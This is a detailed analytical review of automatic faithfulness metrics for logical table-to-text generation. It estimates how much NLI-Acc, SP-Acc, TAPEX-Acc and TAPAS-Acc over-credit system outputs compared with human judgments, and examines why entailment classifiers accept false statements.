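These coincidences are much more common when the only possible answers are true and false. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) used statements about pictures of colored shapes, where a random program has about a one in two chance of returning the right verdict. The dataset paired each statement with four pictures, and they required a program to be right about all four, which lowered the chance to one in 16.

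When SP-Acc scores a new sentence, nobody has told the parser the right verdict, so a program with the wrong meaning can cause an error in either direction. In the medal table from LogicNLG, Mexico has 3 silver medals and Canada has 1. Suppose the parser subtracts in the wrong order:

| Sentence | True? | Program's test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico won 2 more silver medals than Canada | Yes | 1 − 3 = 2 | Reject |
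| Canada won 2 more silver medals than Mexico | No | 3 − 1 = 2 | Accept |

Both programs use the right countries, column and number, so a rule that a program must use every linked item would not exclude them.

TabFact's parser had a correct program among its candidates for fewer than 30% of statements, because both entity linking and program search often failed. In the 100 statements that Chen and colleagues inspected, the parser linked the entities correctly 58% of the time, and when it did, the search found a correct program 51% of the time. Even when the search found a correct program, the ranker could choose a different candidate.

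Early methods for removing spurious programs don't transfer easily to SP-Acc. Pasupat and Liang altered the tables, asked crowdworkers for the new answers and discarded programs that got them wrong, which eliminated 92.1% of the spurious ones. Doing this for every generated sentence would require the human labor that the metric is meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues avoided this labor by running all the candidates for a question on other tables and removing those whose results differed most from the majority. Their method relies on the correct meaning being common among the candidates, but TabFact's parser usually had no correct candidate.

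### NLI-Acc, the entailment score

NLI-Acc uses Table-BERT, which reads the flattened table together with the generated sentence. The metric accepts the sentence if the entailment probability is above 0.5:

```
NLI-Acc = (1/N) × sum over generated sentences Y of
                  [ 1 if p(Y | table) > 0.5, otherwise 0 ]
```

For the Seattle sentence, Table-BERT would have to determine from the flattened table that the two teams met once, without an explicit counting step.

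Table-BERT was unreliable on the harder kind of statement that LogicNLG uses. When Chen and colleagues split the TabFact test set by difficulty, it judged 79% of the plain statements correctly but only 58% of the harder ones. The TabFact parser scored almost the same, at 79% and 59%. Chen and colleagues also noticed that Table-BERT sometimes misjudged easy statements and got hard ones right, while the parser behaved more consistently.

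Generated text can also be less well formed than TabFact's statements. TabFact's workers had to write without typos or grammatical errors, and a later check removed sentences that broke this rule. A GPT-2 system could write "There were 4 time that was a Leading Scorer" and then repeat the same claim in the second half of the sentence. Table-BERT was trained on few if any sentences like this, and it could not label one as meaningless.

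Chen and colleagues reported both metrics because they expected SP-Acc to be more sensitive to errors in numbers and calculations, and NLI-Acc to be more sensitive to errors in meaning.

### The scores and the human judgments

Chen and colleagues scored 14 combinations of model and training method. These are some of the results, in percent:

| System | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
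| LSTM (an older type of neural network), no pretraining | 38.0 | 56.8 | 18.8 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 38.9 | 57.3 | 18.4 |
| Small GPT-2 | 42.1 | 68.7 | 26.6 |
| Small GPT-2, coarse-to-fine | 42.7 | 72.2 | 29.5 |
| Medium GPT-2 | 44.7 | 74.6 | 29.9 |
| Medium GPT-2, reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 73.3 | 27.8 |
| Medium GPT-2, coarse-to-fine | 45.3 | 76.4 | 31.1 |

Both scores are higher for the pretrained models, but from the first row to the last, NLI-Acc gains almost 20 points and SP-Acc only about 7.

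For the human evaluation, graduate students in computer science judged 200 sentences sampled from different models. They put each sentence into one of four categories:

- **Nonsense:** the sentence makes little sense, usually because it is garbled or repetitive.
- **Wrong:** the sentence is fluent but its logic is wrong.
- **Partially correct:** the sentence contains more than one fact, and at least one of them is correct.
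- **Correct:** the sentence is both fluent and logically correct.

Even the best model had only slightly more than 20% of its sentences in the last category. Even if all 200 sentences had come from that model, the margin of error would be five or six percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between that figure and either automatic score. In *Logic2Text*, Chen and colleagues called the result far from acceptable for real-world use. They argued that a generator should receive a logical form along with the table so that it doesn't have to work out the logic itself.

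Some sentences are only partially correct, such as "Canada won 3 gold medals and the most silver medals" when the first claim is true and the second is false. Counting these sentences as correct would raise the human figure and make both metrics look more accurate. But they would have to make up about 56% of all the sentences for the human figure to match NLI-Acc, and about 25% for it to match SP-Acc.

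The stricter count is fairer for judging over-credit, because faithfulness requires support for everything a sentence says. TabFact also treats a statement as refuted if any part of it is wrong, so Table-BERT's training labels followed the strict rule. A parser can also misjudge a partly false sentence if its program covers only the true part.

Taking 20% as the share of correct sentences, NLI-Acc over-credited the best system by about 56 points and SP-Acc by about 25. These figures also limit how many incorrect sentences each metric could have accepted. If the NLI classifier accepted every correct sentence, those would account for 20 of its 76.4 points. The other 56.4 would have to come from the 80% of sentences that were not fully correct, so it must have accepted at least 70% of those. If it accepted none of the correct sentences, it must have accepted about 95% of the incorrect ones.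 The same calculation for the parser gives a range of 32% to 57%. The ranges do not overlap, so the classifier had the higher false-acceptance rate on this system, regardless of how many correct sentences it accepted.

### The test on altered sentences

Chen and colleagues also tested the metrics on sentences whose truth they knew. They asked crowdworkers to reverse the logic of true sentences by changing as few words as possible, for example by replacing "more" with "less". The replacement had to be about as common as the original, so a worker could change 1 to 2 or 3 but not to 9999. Chen and colleagues used these pairs mainly to test the text generators, checking whether a model gave the true version a higher probability than the altered one. The best system did so for 66% of the pairs.

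Chen and colleagues used the pairs to test the metrics. The parser was right 60% of the time and the classifier 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier was slightly better at telling true sentences from false ones, even though its score for generated text was much further from the human figure.

The two acceptance rates explain how this can happen. Let a be a metric's true-acceptance rate, b its false-acceptance rate, and c the share of a system's sentences that are correct. Then:

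```
accuracy on the pairs:   (a + (1 − b)) / 2
score for a system:      c × a + (1 − c) × b
```

Accuracy depends only on the difference between a and b, which is 20 points for the parser and 30 for the classifier. The score also depends on how high the two rates are, especially b when most of a system's sentences are false. Setting c to 20% and assuming that the metrics treat generated sentences in the same way as the altered pairs, the two equations give these estimates:

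| | Accuracy on pairs | True sentences accepted | False sentences accepted | Score | Over-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser (SP-Acc) | 60% | 61% | 41% | 45% | 25 points |
| Classifier (NLI-Acc) | 65% | about 100% | 70% | 76% | 56 points |

By these estimates, the classifier accepted almost every true sentence and most of the false ones. The parser rejected many more sentences of both kinds, so its score was lower and closer to the human figure.

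That closeness does not make the parser a good metric. A check that rejected every sentence would score 0, only about 20 points from the human figure, but would be useless. SP-Acc looks accurate partly because some of its errors cancel out, since each true sentence it wrongly rejects offsets a false one it wrongly accepts.

### Comparing systems

Chen and colleagues warned that neither score could reliably measure the proportion of sentences that the table entails, and they described the existing models for measuring fidelity as premature. They still considered the scores useful for developing better systems because the scores changed little with different random starting points or settings. The scores also followed the same trends as the human judgments in comparisons between different kinds of systems.

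This defense is reasonable if a metric over-credits every system by about the same amount, but NLI-Acc does not seem to have done so. If the classifier's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect sentences were the same for every system, and 30 points apart as on the altered pairs, then going from no correct sentences to 20% would raise the score by only 6 points. The actual difference between the weakest and best systems was almost 20 points, so the classifier must also have been responding to something other than correctness. Fluency is one possibility, because the human evaluation found that pretrained models wrote much less nonsense.

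A different problem with SP-Acc is that training a generator to increase it can make the output worse by other measures. The reinforcement learning experiment used the parser-based check as the reward. SP-Acc rose from 44.7 to 45.5, the highest score of any system, but NLI-Acc fell from 74.6 to 73.3 and people found more nonsense in the output. Chen and colleagues also reported that reinforcement learning improved only the fidelity metric it optimized and made the text less fluent.

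The human readers could also see where the reasoning failed, which neither score shows. The best system did well at ordering entities and relating two of them, reasonably well at counting and finding the highest or lowest value, and much worse at claims that something was the only one of its kind. It could not calculate sums or averages.

Later papers adopted both scores as standard measures for LogicNLG. *PLOG* (2022) reported them for comparison with earlier work, but added new metrics because the classifier was "overly positive" and the parser often produced irrelevant programs.

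## 2022: the entailment score is found too generous

When Chen and colleagues released LogicNLG in 2020, they listed better automatic metrics as one of the open problems. Two years later, new systems scored above 80% on NLI-Acc, although people judged only about half of their sentences correct. *PLOG*, which introduced a new way of training such systems, therefore added two metrics, TAPEX-Acc and TAPAS-Acc. On *PLOG*'s own systems, the new metrics over-credited the output by 12 to 14 points on average, compared with 33 for NLI-Acc. Other researchers came to treat TAPEX-Acc as the reliable one, partly because of a claim about TAPAS-Acc that was wrongly attributed to *PLOG*.

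### What was wrong with the older scores

*PLOG* criticizes SP-Acc for producing irrelevant programs, and Table-BERT for seeming "overly positive" and getting only 65.1% of TabFact's test statements right. It does not count the irrelevant programs or measure how many false sentences Table-BERT accepted. Its main evidence that Table-BERT was too generous comes from its human study.

They kept the parser unchanged and looked for better classifiers. TAPEX-Acc and TAPAS-Acc work like NLI-Acc but use stronger models in place of Table-BERT. After fine-tuning on TabFact, TAPAS classifies 81.0% of the test statements correctly and TAPEX 84.2%.

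### How TAPAS works

In *TAPAS*, Herzig, Nowak and colleagues (2020) built a model that answers questions about tables without generating a logical form. It is a version of BERT that also receives the row and column of each word in the table and, for numbers and dates, the rank within the column. Table-BERT had to infer these from the flattened text. They trained TAPAS on 6.2 million Wikipedia tables and the text around them, hiding some words and cells for the model to fill in.

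TAPAS runs a very small program when it answers a question. It selects cells and chooses an operation: count, sum, average or none. One example asks for the average time as champion of the top two wrestlers in a table. The correct response is to select the cells 3,749 and 3,103 and choose "average", and ordinary code then calculates 3,426.

The metric uses a different version that has no such step. In *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training*, Eisenschlos, Krichine and Müller (2020) adapted TAPAS to return a single probability that the table supports a sentence. They thought filling in hidden words taught the model little about how a sentence relates to a table, so before fine-tuning it on TabFact, they trained it on millions of automatically written statements of two kinds.

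To make counterfactual statements, a program took a sentence from Wikipedia and replaced a name or number with another from the same table column. "Greg Norman has the highest earnings" became "Steve Elkington has the highest earnings". The replacement doesn't always make the sentence false. In a sample of 100, the table refuted 82% of the altered sentences that also mentioned something else from the original row, but only 22% of the others. Most of the sentences were in the second group, so the table refuted only about 30% of the supposedly false examples overall, though the examples still improved the model.

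A program generated the synthetic statements by combining calculations according to a simple grammar. One example is "The sum of Earnings when Country is Australia is 2,909,311". The program also computed each answer, which established whether the statement was true.

Without counterfactual or synthetic statements, a model the size of Table-BERT scored 69.9% on TabFact. Adding counterfactual statements raised this to 75.2%, adding synthetic ones raised it to 77.9%, and adding both raised it to 78.5%. A larger model reached 81.0%. On TabFact's harder statements, the kind that LogicNLG uses, the larger model scored 75.6%, compared with 58.2% for Table-BERT.

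Eisenschlos and colleagues also trained the smaller model nine times to see how much it was guessing. Without the extra training, there were 24.2% of statements that all nine copies got right, and with it there were 55.5%. The model still tended to fail on statements that needed several steps, such as "In 1982, the Kansas City Chiefs played more away games than home games", which requires two counts and a comparison.

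### How TAPEX works

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *TAPEX*, trained a language model to predict the results of database queries. They used BART, a model that reads one text and writes another, and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The training went as follows:

1. A program filled in SQL templates with column names and values from about 1,500 Wikipedia tables, producing up to 5 million queries.
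2. A real database engine ran each query and recorded the result. For example, one query selects the rows whose country is France, sorts them by year and returns the first city, which is Paris.
3. BART received the query and the flattened table and learned to write the same result.
4. For TabFact, the model received a sentence in place of the query. A small classifier on top of the model learned to label the sentence true or false.

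After step 3, the model gave the right result for 89.6% of nearly 20,000 queries on tables it had not seen. That is high for a neural network, but the database engine that supplied the correct answers makes no such errors.

The SQL training accounts for only a small part of TAPEX's lead over Table-BERT. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BART on TabFact without the SQL training, it scored 80.8%, 15.7 points more than Table-BERT. Adding that training raised the score by 3.4 points overall, and from 76.0% to 79.6% on the harder statements.

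### Imitating a program and running one

TAPEX-Acc and TAPAS-Acc are entailment metrics, like NLI-Acc, because both take the sentence and the table as input and return a probability. TAPEX-Acc is easy to mistake for an execution-based check because TAPEX learned from SQL, but it does not write or run a query when it scores a sentence. TAPAS-Acc does not select cells or pass numbers to ordinary code, and neither metric uses questions to check the sentence.

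TAPEX may have learned from its SQL examples how to subtract one country's medals from another's, but like Table-BERT, it doesn't have to do so when it judges a sentence. Its output also doesn't show which numbers it compared, whereas readers can inspect the program behind an execution-based check.

TAPEX's SQL training also left out translating sentences into queries, the step where execution-based checks most often fail. Each training query already specified which columns, values and operations to use. When Liu and colleagues used TAPEX to translate questions into SQL, it did not significantly outperform plain BART. They thought this was partly because the SQL training did not teach the model to connect ordinary phrases with the right parts of a table.

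Table-BERT, TAPAS and TAPEX were also all trained on the same TabFact examples, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

### Six systems compared

*PLOG* tested three language models: T5-base, T5-large and BART-large. Each model learned to write LogicNLG sentences, both with and without first learning to write logical forms.

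For that stage, a program built logical forms from 35 templates, running each part on the table as it filled in the template, so every finished form was true. After this training, 92.2% of the logical forms that T5-large wrote on held-out data were true. They were easy to check because they were already programs. Once the model switched to writing sentences, people or metrics had to judge them, and people found 66% correct.

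The systems could still get a table completely wrong. Given a list of New Jersey Nets basketball games, T5-large without the extra stage wrote that the game against Minnesota had the highest attendance. That game had the lowest in the list, at 13,461, while the highest was 18,711, against Miami.

This table gives the scores on LogicNLG, in percent. The last two rows are calculated from the scores above them.

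| System | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc | TAPEX-Acc | TAPAS-Acc | Judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 48.2 | 80.4 | 52.4 | 56.2 | 40.5 |
| PLOG with T5-base | 48.9 | 85.5 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 40.0 |
| T5-large | 48.4 | 85.9 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 55.0 |
| PLOG with T5-large | 54.1 | 89.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| BART-large | 49.6 | 85.4 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 49.5 |
| PLOG with BART-large | 50.5 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 67.5 |
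| **Average** | 50.0 | 85.9 | 65.4 | 67.0 | 53.1 |
| **Average over-credit** | −3.1 | 32.8 | 12.3 | 14.0 | |

NLI-Acc over-credited every system by 21 to 46 points. It also gave all six systems similar scores, from 80 to 89, while the human scores ranged from 40 to 67.5. TAPEX-Acc and TAPAS-Acc also over-credited every system, but by much less, and their scores varied almost as widely as the human scores.

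SP-Acc has the smallest average error because its over- and underestimates offset each other. It over-credited PLOG with T5-base by 9 points and under-credited PLOG with BART-large by 17. Its average absolute error was 8.7 points, while a metric that gave every system a score of 50 would have been off by 9.8.

The team also rescored two of the 2020 systems with the new metrics. Coarse-to-fine generation had raised the small GPT-2 model's NLI-Acc by 3.5 points. On the same output, TAPAS-Acc was almost unchanged and TAPEX-Acc fell by 1.4 points, so the gain in faithfulness may not have been real.

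### The human study

Three graduate students judged 200 test examples for each system without knowing which system had written them. They used the same four categories as the LogicNLG study, scored from 0 for nonsense to 3 for correct. A sentence counted as correct if at least two students gave it a 3. Their chance-corrected agreement was high, at 0.82.

With 200 sentences, each human figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. NLI-Acc over-credits every system by well over that margin, but TAPEX-Acc's over-credit for PLOG with BART-large is within it. The automatic scores cover the whole test set of 4,305 sentences, so the people and the metrics did not judge exactly the same text. Because the team published only totals for each system, their results do not show which false sentences a metric accepted.

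The rule for partly correct sentences matters more. Like the LogicNLG study, this one did not count them as correct. The students' average scores make it possible to estimate the effect of a more lenient rule:

```
average score ≈ 3 × correct + 2 × partly correct + 1 × wrong + 0 × nonsense
```

Across the six systems, the average human score was 2.13 and the share of correct sentences was 53%. Partly correct sentences must have made up roughly 7% to 27%, depending on how many were nonsense. Counting them as correct would raise the human-judged share of correct sentences to between 60% and 80%. NLI-Acc, at 86%, would still be too high, but TAPEX-Acc and TAPAS-Acc would fall inside that range. The evidence that NLI-Acc is too generous is therefore much stronger than the evidence against the other two.

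The same students also judged sentences for ContLog, a dataset the team made from *Logic2Text*. In ContLog, highlighted table cells show what the system should write about. The six systems did better on this task, with 68% of their sentences judged correct on average. TAPEX-Acc over-credited them by 7.9 points and TAPAS-Acc by 4.0, so TAPAS-Acc was closer to the human judgments here.

### A gain that people did not see

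Metrics are often used to decide whether a new method works, so they need to detect real improvements. The table below shows how many percentage points each score on LogicNLG changed by when *PLOG* added its preparatory training.

| Model | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc | TAPEX-Acc | TAPAS-Acc | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | +0.7 | +5.1 | +9.3 | +6.1 | −0.5 |
| T5-large | +5.7 | +3.1 | +10.4 | +9.8 | +11.0 |
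| BART-large | +0.9 | +3.5 | +10.4 | +7.3 | +18.0 |

For T5-base, all four metrics rose, but people judged 80 of the 200 sentences correct, compared with 81 before. NLI-Acc rose most for this model. TAPEX-Acc rose by 9 to 10 points for all three models, although the human figures were very different.

Chance could explain part of the mismatch. Comparing two samples of 200 sentences gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so a real gain of several points could have gone unnoticed. But the students' average score didn't rise either, going from 1.87 to 1.84.

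The team pointed out the inconsistency but did not explain it. They had suggested that the T5-base system scored slightly lower on BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference sentences, because it wrote faithful sentences about different facts. The human study does not support this, since people found no more faithful sentences than before. On ContLog, however, the same training raised T5-base's share of correct sentences from 58.0% to 71.5%.

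### A second team's results

Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022), in *R2D2*, published similar evidence the same year. Their method trains a system both to write sentences and to recognize ones in which a name or other detail has been replaced. They tested it on three datasets, with three people judging 200 samples from each. These are the results for the system trained with their method, in percent:

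| Dataset | Task | NLI-Acc | Judged faithful by people | Over-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | Describe highlighted cells | 91.3 | 83.2 | 8.1 |
| FeTaQA | Answer a question in a sentence | 77.9 | 68.7 | 9.3 |
| LogicNLG | Write a sentence that needs reasoning | 85.6 | 41.2 | 44.4 |

NLI-Acc over-credited the LogicNLG output by far the most. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a metric can only over-credit unfaithful sentences and the ToTTo output had few of them. But NLI-Acc also scored the LogicNLG output higher than the FeTaQA output, although people found the LogicNLG output much less faithful.

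In a separate reliability test, Nan and colleagues found that NLI-Acc rejected about 14% of faithful sentences and accepted about 36% of unfaithful ones. With those error rates, a system with 41% faithful sentences would score about 57%, not 85.6%. The classifier must have accepted a larger share of the unfaithful sentences in the LogicNLG output than it did in that test.

### How the claim changed as others repeated it

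In *Loft*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (February 2023) cited the PLOG team for finding that NLI-Acc is overly positive and that TAPEX-Acc is more reliable. The PLOG results do support the claim that TAPEX-Acc is more reliable than NLI-Acc, though the original paper had justified TAPEX-Acc only by its accuracy on TabFact.

The new study's own results were less favorable to TAPEX-Acc. Four expert annotators judged the output of three systems, with five sentences for each of 50 tables:

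| System | NLI-Acc | TAPEX-Acc | Judged faithful by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEVTC | 77.9 | 55.6 | 63.5 |
| R2D2 | 85.6 | 60.2 | 71.5 |
| LoFT | 86.9 | 61.8 | 75.0 |

On average, NLI-Acc was 13 points above the human figures for these systems, and TAPEX-Acc was 11 points below them. TAPEX-Acc was only slightly closer, but it did not over-credit any of the systems.

In the R2D2 row, annotators judged 71.5% of the system's LogicNLG sentences faithful, whereas Nan and colleagues had earlier found only 41.2% faithful. Both studies asked whether the table supported every fact in the sentence, and the annotators within each study agreed well with one another. TAPEX-Acc's score of 60.2 is 19 points too high by the earlier count and 11 points too low by the later one. Whether a metric over-credits a system, and by how much, can therefore depend on which group of annotators it is compared with.

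LoFT's own scores should also be read with some caution. Its last step removes any sentence that a classifier trained on TabFact rejects. Zhao, Qi and colleagues acknowledged that this might bias NLI-Acc and TAPEX-Acc, whose classifiers were also trained on TabFact.

In May 2023, *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the criticism to TAPAS-Acc. It cited *PLOG* and the LoFT study for the statement that NLI-Acc and TAPAS-Acc are overly positive, while TAPEX-Acc is more reliable. But *PLOG* makes this criticism only of Table-BERT, the model behind NLI-Acc, and the LoFT study did not use TAPAS-Acc. In the *PLOG* results, TAPAS-Acc scores were on average 1.6 points higher than TAPEX-Acc scores on LogicNLG and 4 points lower on ContLog.

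The May 2023 study does not show that TAPAS-Acc is too generous either. For the four older systems that people judged, TAPAS-Acc was 8 to 14 points below the human figure. TAPEX-Acc followed the human judgments more closely across systems, which is a reason to prefer it but not evidence that TAPAS-Acc is too generous.

By September 2023, the claim no longer included NLI-Acc. *Effective Distillation of Table-based Reasoning Ability from LLMs* (2023) cites the same two papers to say that TAPAS-Acc is overly positive and TAPEX-Acc more reliable. TAPEX-Acc was still preferred in October 2025, when *FreshTab* (2025), a benchmark built from new tables, reported TAPEX scores in its main text as "the more reliable of the two" and put the TAPAS scores in an appendix.

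## Why an entailment classifier passes false statements

People judged an average of 53% of the sentences from the six systems in *PLOG* correct, but NLI-Acc accepted 86%. Its classifier must have accepted most of the false sentences. How far such a score exceeds the true accuracy depends on how often the classifier accepts false sentences, how often it rejects true ones, and how many false sentences the system writes. Why the classifier accepts so many false sentences is less certain, because researchers have tested most of the proposed causes on summaries or everyday sentences rather than on tables.

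### From error rates to a score

Suppose a system writes 100 sentences, of which 50 are faithful. A classifier that accepts 96% of faithful sentences and 74% of unfaithful ones will accept 48 of the first group and 37 of the second, so the system scores 85%. As before, a is the true-acceptance rate and b the false-acceptance rate. If f is the true share of faithful sentences, the expected score s and the over-credit are:

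```
s     = f × a + (1 − f) × b
s − f = (1 − f) × b − f × (1 − a)
```

The over-credit is the share of sentences that the metric wrongly accepts minus the share that it wrongly rejects. The two shares are equal at the break-even point:

```
f = b / (1 − a + b)
```

The metric over-credits any system whose true share is below this break-even point and under-credits any system above it. In the example, the point is 0.74 / 0.78, or about 95%, so almost every system would score too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same threshold for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their example, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, so the break-even point is 75%.

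The same classifier can therefore over-credit one system and under-credit another, and NLI-Acc under-credited some of the GPT-4 output that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2023. The formula also explains why NLI-Acc gave such similar scores to systems of very different quality. When f rises by 10 points, the score rises by only 10 × (a − b), or 2.2 points in the example.

### Acceptance rates for six systems

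*PLOG* reports total scores but not acceptance rates. They can be estimated by assuming that each metric has the same a and b for all six systems. The score is then a straight line in f, which starts at b when no sentences are faithful and ends at a when all of them are. Fitting a line to the six pairs of automatic and human scores by least squares gives these values:

| Metric | a | b | a − b | Break-even point | Implied accuracy | Accuracy on TabFact's harder statements |
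|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI-Acc | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 95% | 61% | 58% |
| TAPEX-Acc | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 89% | 83% | 80% |
| TAPAS-Acc | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 86% | 79% | 76% |
| SP-Acc | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 49% | 57% | 59% |

The implied accuracy is for an equal mix of true and false sentences.

These rates are a rough illustration based on six data points, not a measurement. The scatter leaves a margin of error on b of about 0.10 for NLI-Acc and about 0.20 for TAPEX-Acc. Leaving out T5-base alone raises b for NLI-Acc from 0.74 to 0.79.

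Two comparisons suggest that the estimates are reasonable. The implied accuracies are close to the accuracies on TabFact, which was not used in the fit. The estimated rates also roughly predict the scores of the best LogicNLG system from 2020, in which slightly more than 20% of sentences were correct. The predicted scores are 79% for NLI-Acc and 46% for SP-Acc, and the actual scores were 76.4% and 45.3%.

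The assumption of constant rates fails for weaker systems. The oldest type of network in Chen and colleagues' 2020 comparison had an NLI-Acc of 56.8%, which is below b, so no value of f could produce it. The score is probably this low because the network's output contained nonsense.

NLI-Acc and TAPEX-Acc accept about the same share of true sentences, but NLI-Acc accepts about three in four false ones, compared with about three in ten for TAPEX-Acc.

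SP-Acc hardly separates true sentences from false ones. With only six points, a line this shallow could arise by chance even if the parser accepted true and false sentences equally often. SP-Acc's average was still close to the human average because the two measures agree at 49%, which happens to be near the middle of the range for these systems.

Errors can cancel like this with any metric. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an LLM judge that made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which changed the measured rate by only 4 points.

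The NLI-Acc classifier separates true statements from false ones poorly, and it leans toward accepting statements. Poor separation alone doesn't explain this leaning, since a classifier that ignored the table and guessed evenly would also separate them poorly but would accept only half of each group.

### Weak arithmetic

The best-supported reason for the weak separation is that the classifier is poor at arithmetic. Table-BERT, the classifier behind NLI-Acc, did much worse on TabFact statements that involve counting, comparing or calculating than on plain ones. Its accuracy also depended on the order in which it read the table, which makes no difference to a count or sum. In Chen and colleagues' TabFact experiments, its overall accuracy fell from 65% to about 57% when it read the table column by column instead of row by row.

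Some statements also take several calculations to check. One false TabFact statement is that there are five candidates, two Democrats and three Republicans. Checking it takes three counts, and a classifier that gets any of them wrong can miss the error.

Better training in calculation helps. TAPAS became much more accurate on TabFact after its developers added millions of automatically calculated statements to its training data, and TAPAS-Acc has about half the estimated false-acceptance rate of NLI-Acc. TAPAS also differs from Table-BERT in other ways, so the training in calculation may not explain the whole difference.

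Weak arithmetic does not explain the classifier's bias toward accepting statements, because a classifier that can't count could just as easily reject a true statement as accept a false one. Imbalanced training labels are also an unlikely explanation, since TabFact's training set has only slightly more true statements than false ones.

### Clues in the statement alone

A classifier can also learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right label in its training data without the reasoning the task is supposed to require. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested for shortcuts in SNLI, the photo-caption dataset by Bowman and colleagues, by training a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34% of the time,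 but it was right 67% of the time. On MultiNLI, the dataset behind many of the summary metrics, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35% for the most common label.

The clues came from the habits of the crowdworkers:

- **Entailment:** workers often made a caption more general, with words such as "animal", "outdoors" and "at least". They also wrote shorter sentences.
- **Neutral:** they added a purpose or a cause, or a describing word such as "tall" or "sad".
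- **Contradiction:** they used words such as "nobody" and "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example about two dogs in a field contained several of the same clues.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested full classifiers, which see both sentences. They divided the test examples into easy ones, which the simple classifier had labeled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabeled. ESIM, the classifier that failed to improve summaries in Falke and colleagues' final test, scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI examples and 71.3% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored about 86% on the easy examples and 59% on the hard ones. Much of its apparent skill therefore depended on the clues.

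Examples written by language models contain similar clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the experiment on datasets written by three models, and classifiers that saw only the second sentence again scored highly. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce some of the same clues.

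This shortcut has not been found in TabFact, where BERT did no better than guessing when it saw the statements without the tables, even on the harder statements. Shortcuts in the wording alone are therefore an unlikely cause of NLI-Acc's errors, although they are an established problem for classifiers trained on SNLI or MultiNLI.

Testing a classifier without the table can't reveal shortcuts that involve the table, such as accepting a statement because its names and numbers appear there. SNLI contains a similar clue, since every word of the second sentence also appears in the first in 8.8% of entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of other pairs. A classifier could learn from these pairs that repeated words mean entailment. It would then accept the false medal sentence, because all the names and numbers in that sentence come from the table. Table-BERT may have learned such a rule, but this is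 a conjecture.

### Copied words and empty phrases

The evidence about word overlap is stronger for summaries. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared metrics with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Density can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. The paper used human ratings of 16 systems that summarized CNN/DailyMail articles, and tested FactCC and DAE, an entailment metric that checks the grammatical links between words.

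| Metric | Correlation with people | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

DAE and FactCC both correlated more strongly with density than with the human ratings. Density correlated with the human ratings about as strongly as DAE did, and more strongly than FactCC did.

Durmus and colleagues also checked how often each metric ranked pairs of systems correctly. Over all pairs, FactCC was right 79% of the time and DAE 80%. Among systems that were faithful but copied little, both fell to 38%, which is worse than guessing. These systems all copied about equally little, so copying was no longer useful for ranking them.

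A correlation alone doesn't prove that a metric relies on copying, so Durmus and colleagues also trained a metric to ignore copying. They trained a network to judge faithfulness and predict density, but reversed the training signal for the second task so that the network would discard information about density. It was 59% accurate on the difficult pairs, compared with 28% for a similar network trained without this step. The improvement is good evidence that relying on copying had caused errors in the ordinary version.

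Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to summaries. These additions raised the scores of SummaC and three newer specialized metrics by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is comparable to the effect of correcting real errors. Replacing the whole summary with such a phrase raised the scores of these metrics by more than 0.2.

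In one example, chosen because it was striking, a metric called AlignScore gave 0.33 to a summary that stated a UK release date for the PlayStation 4. Appending a sentence that said the summary contained information from the document raised the score to 0.76. With a cut-off of 0.5, this uninformative sentence would have changed the result from rejection to acceptance.

GPT-4o-mini, a language model, was much harder to mislead in this way, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false claims. In about 3% of cases, it scored a true but unsupported summary above one that the altered article supported. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher only 0.2% of the time.

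These experiments show that irrelevant features can make learned metrics more likely to accept a text. The experiments used summaries, so it is again a conjecture that Table-BERT, TAPAS or TAPEX respond the same way to sentences about tables.

### False statements unlike the ones in training

Two further explanations concern the way researchers built TabFact and LogicNLG.

The classifiers learned to recognize false statements from true ones that crowdworkers had rewritten to make them false. Zhao and colleagues suspect that TAPAS and TAPEX overfit to these rewrites, learning details that don't carry over to other errors. Both were more accurate on TabFact than a check based on GPT-4, but they followed human judgments of generated text less closely.

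Chen and colleagues also told workers to avoid vague words such as "few", so the classifier had little training on vague claims. It also had little training on claims that the table neither supports nor refutes, and a text generator may write both kinds.

Zhao and colleagues did not test their suspicion, and the estimated rates offer little support for it. If generated errors were much harder to recognize than rewritten statements, the implied accuracies would be well below those on TabFact. They are about the same, although the margins of error are too wide to rule out a moderate difference.

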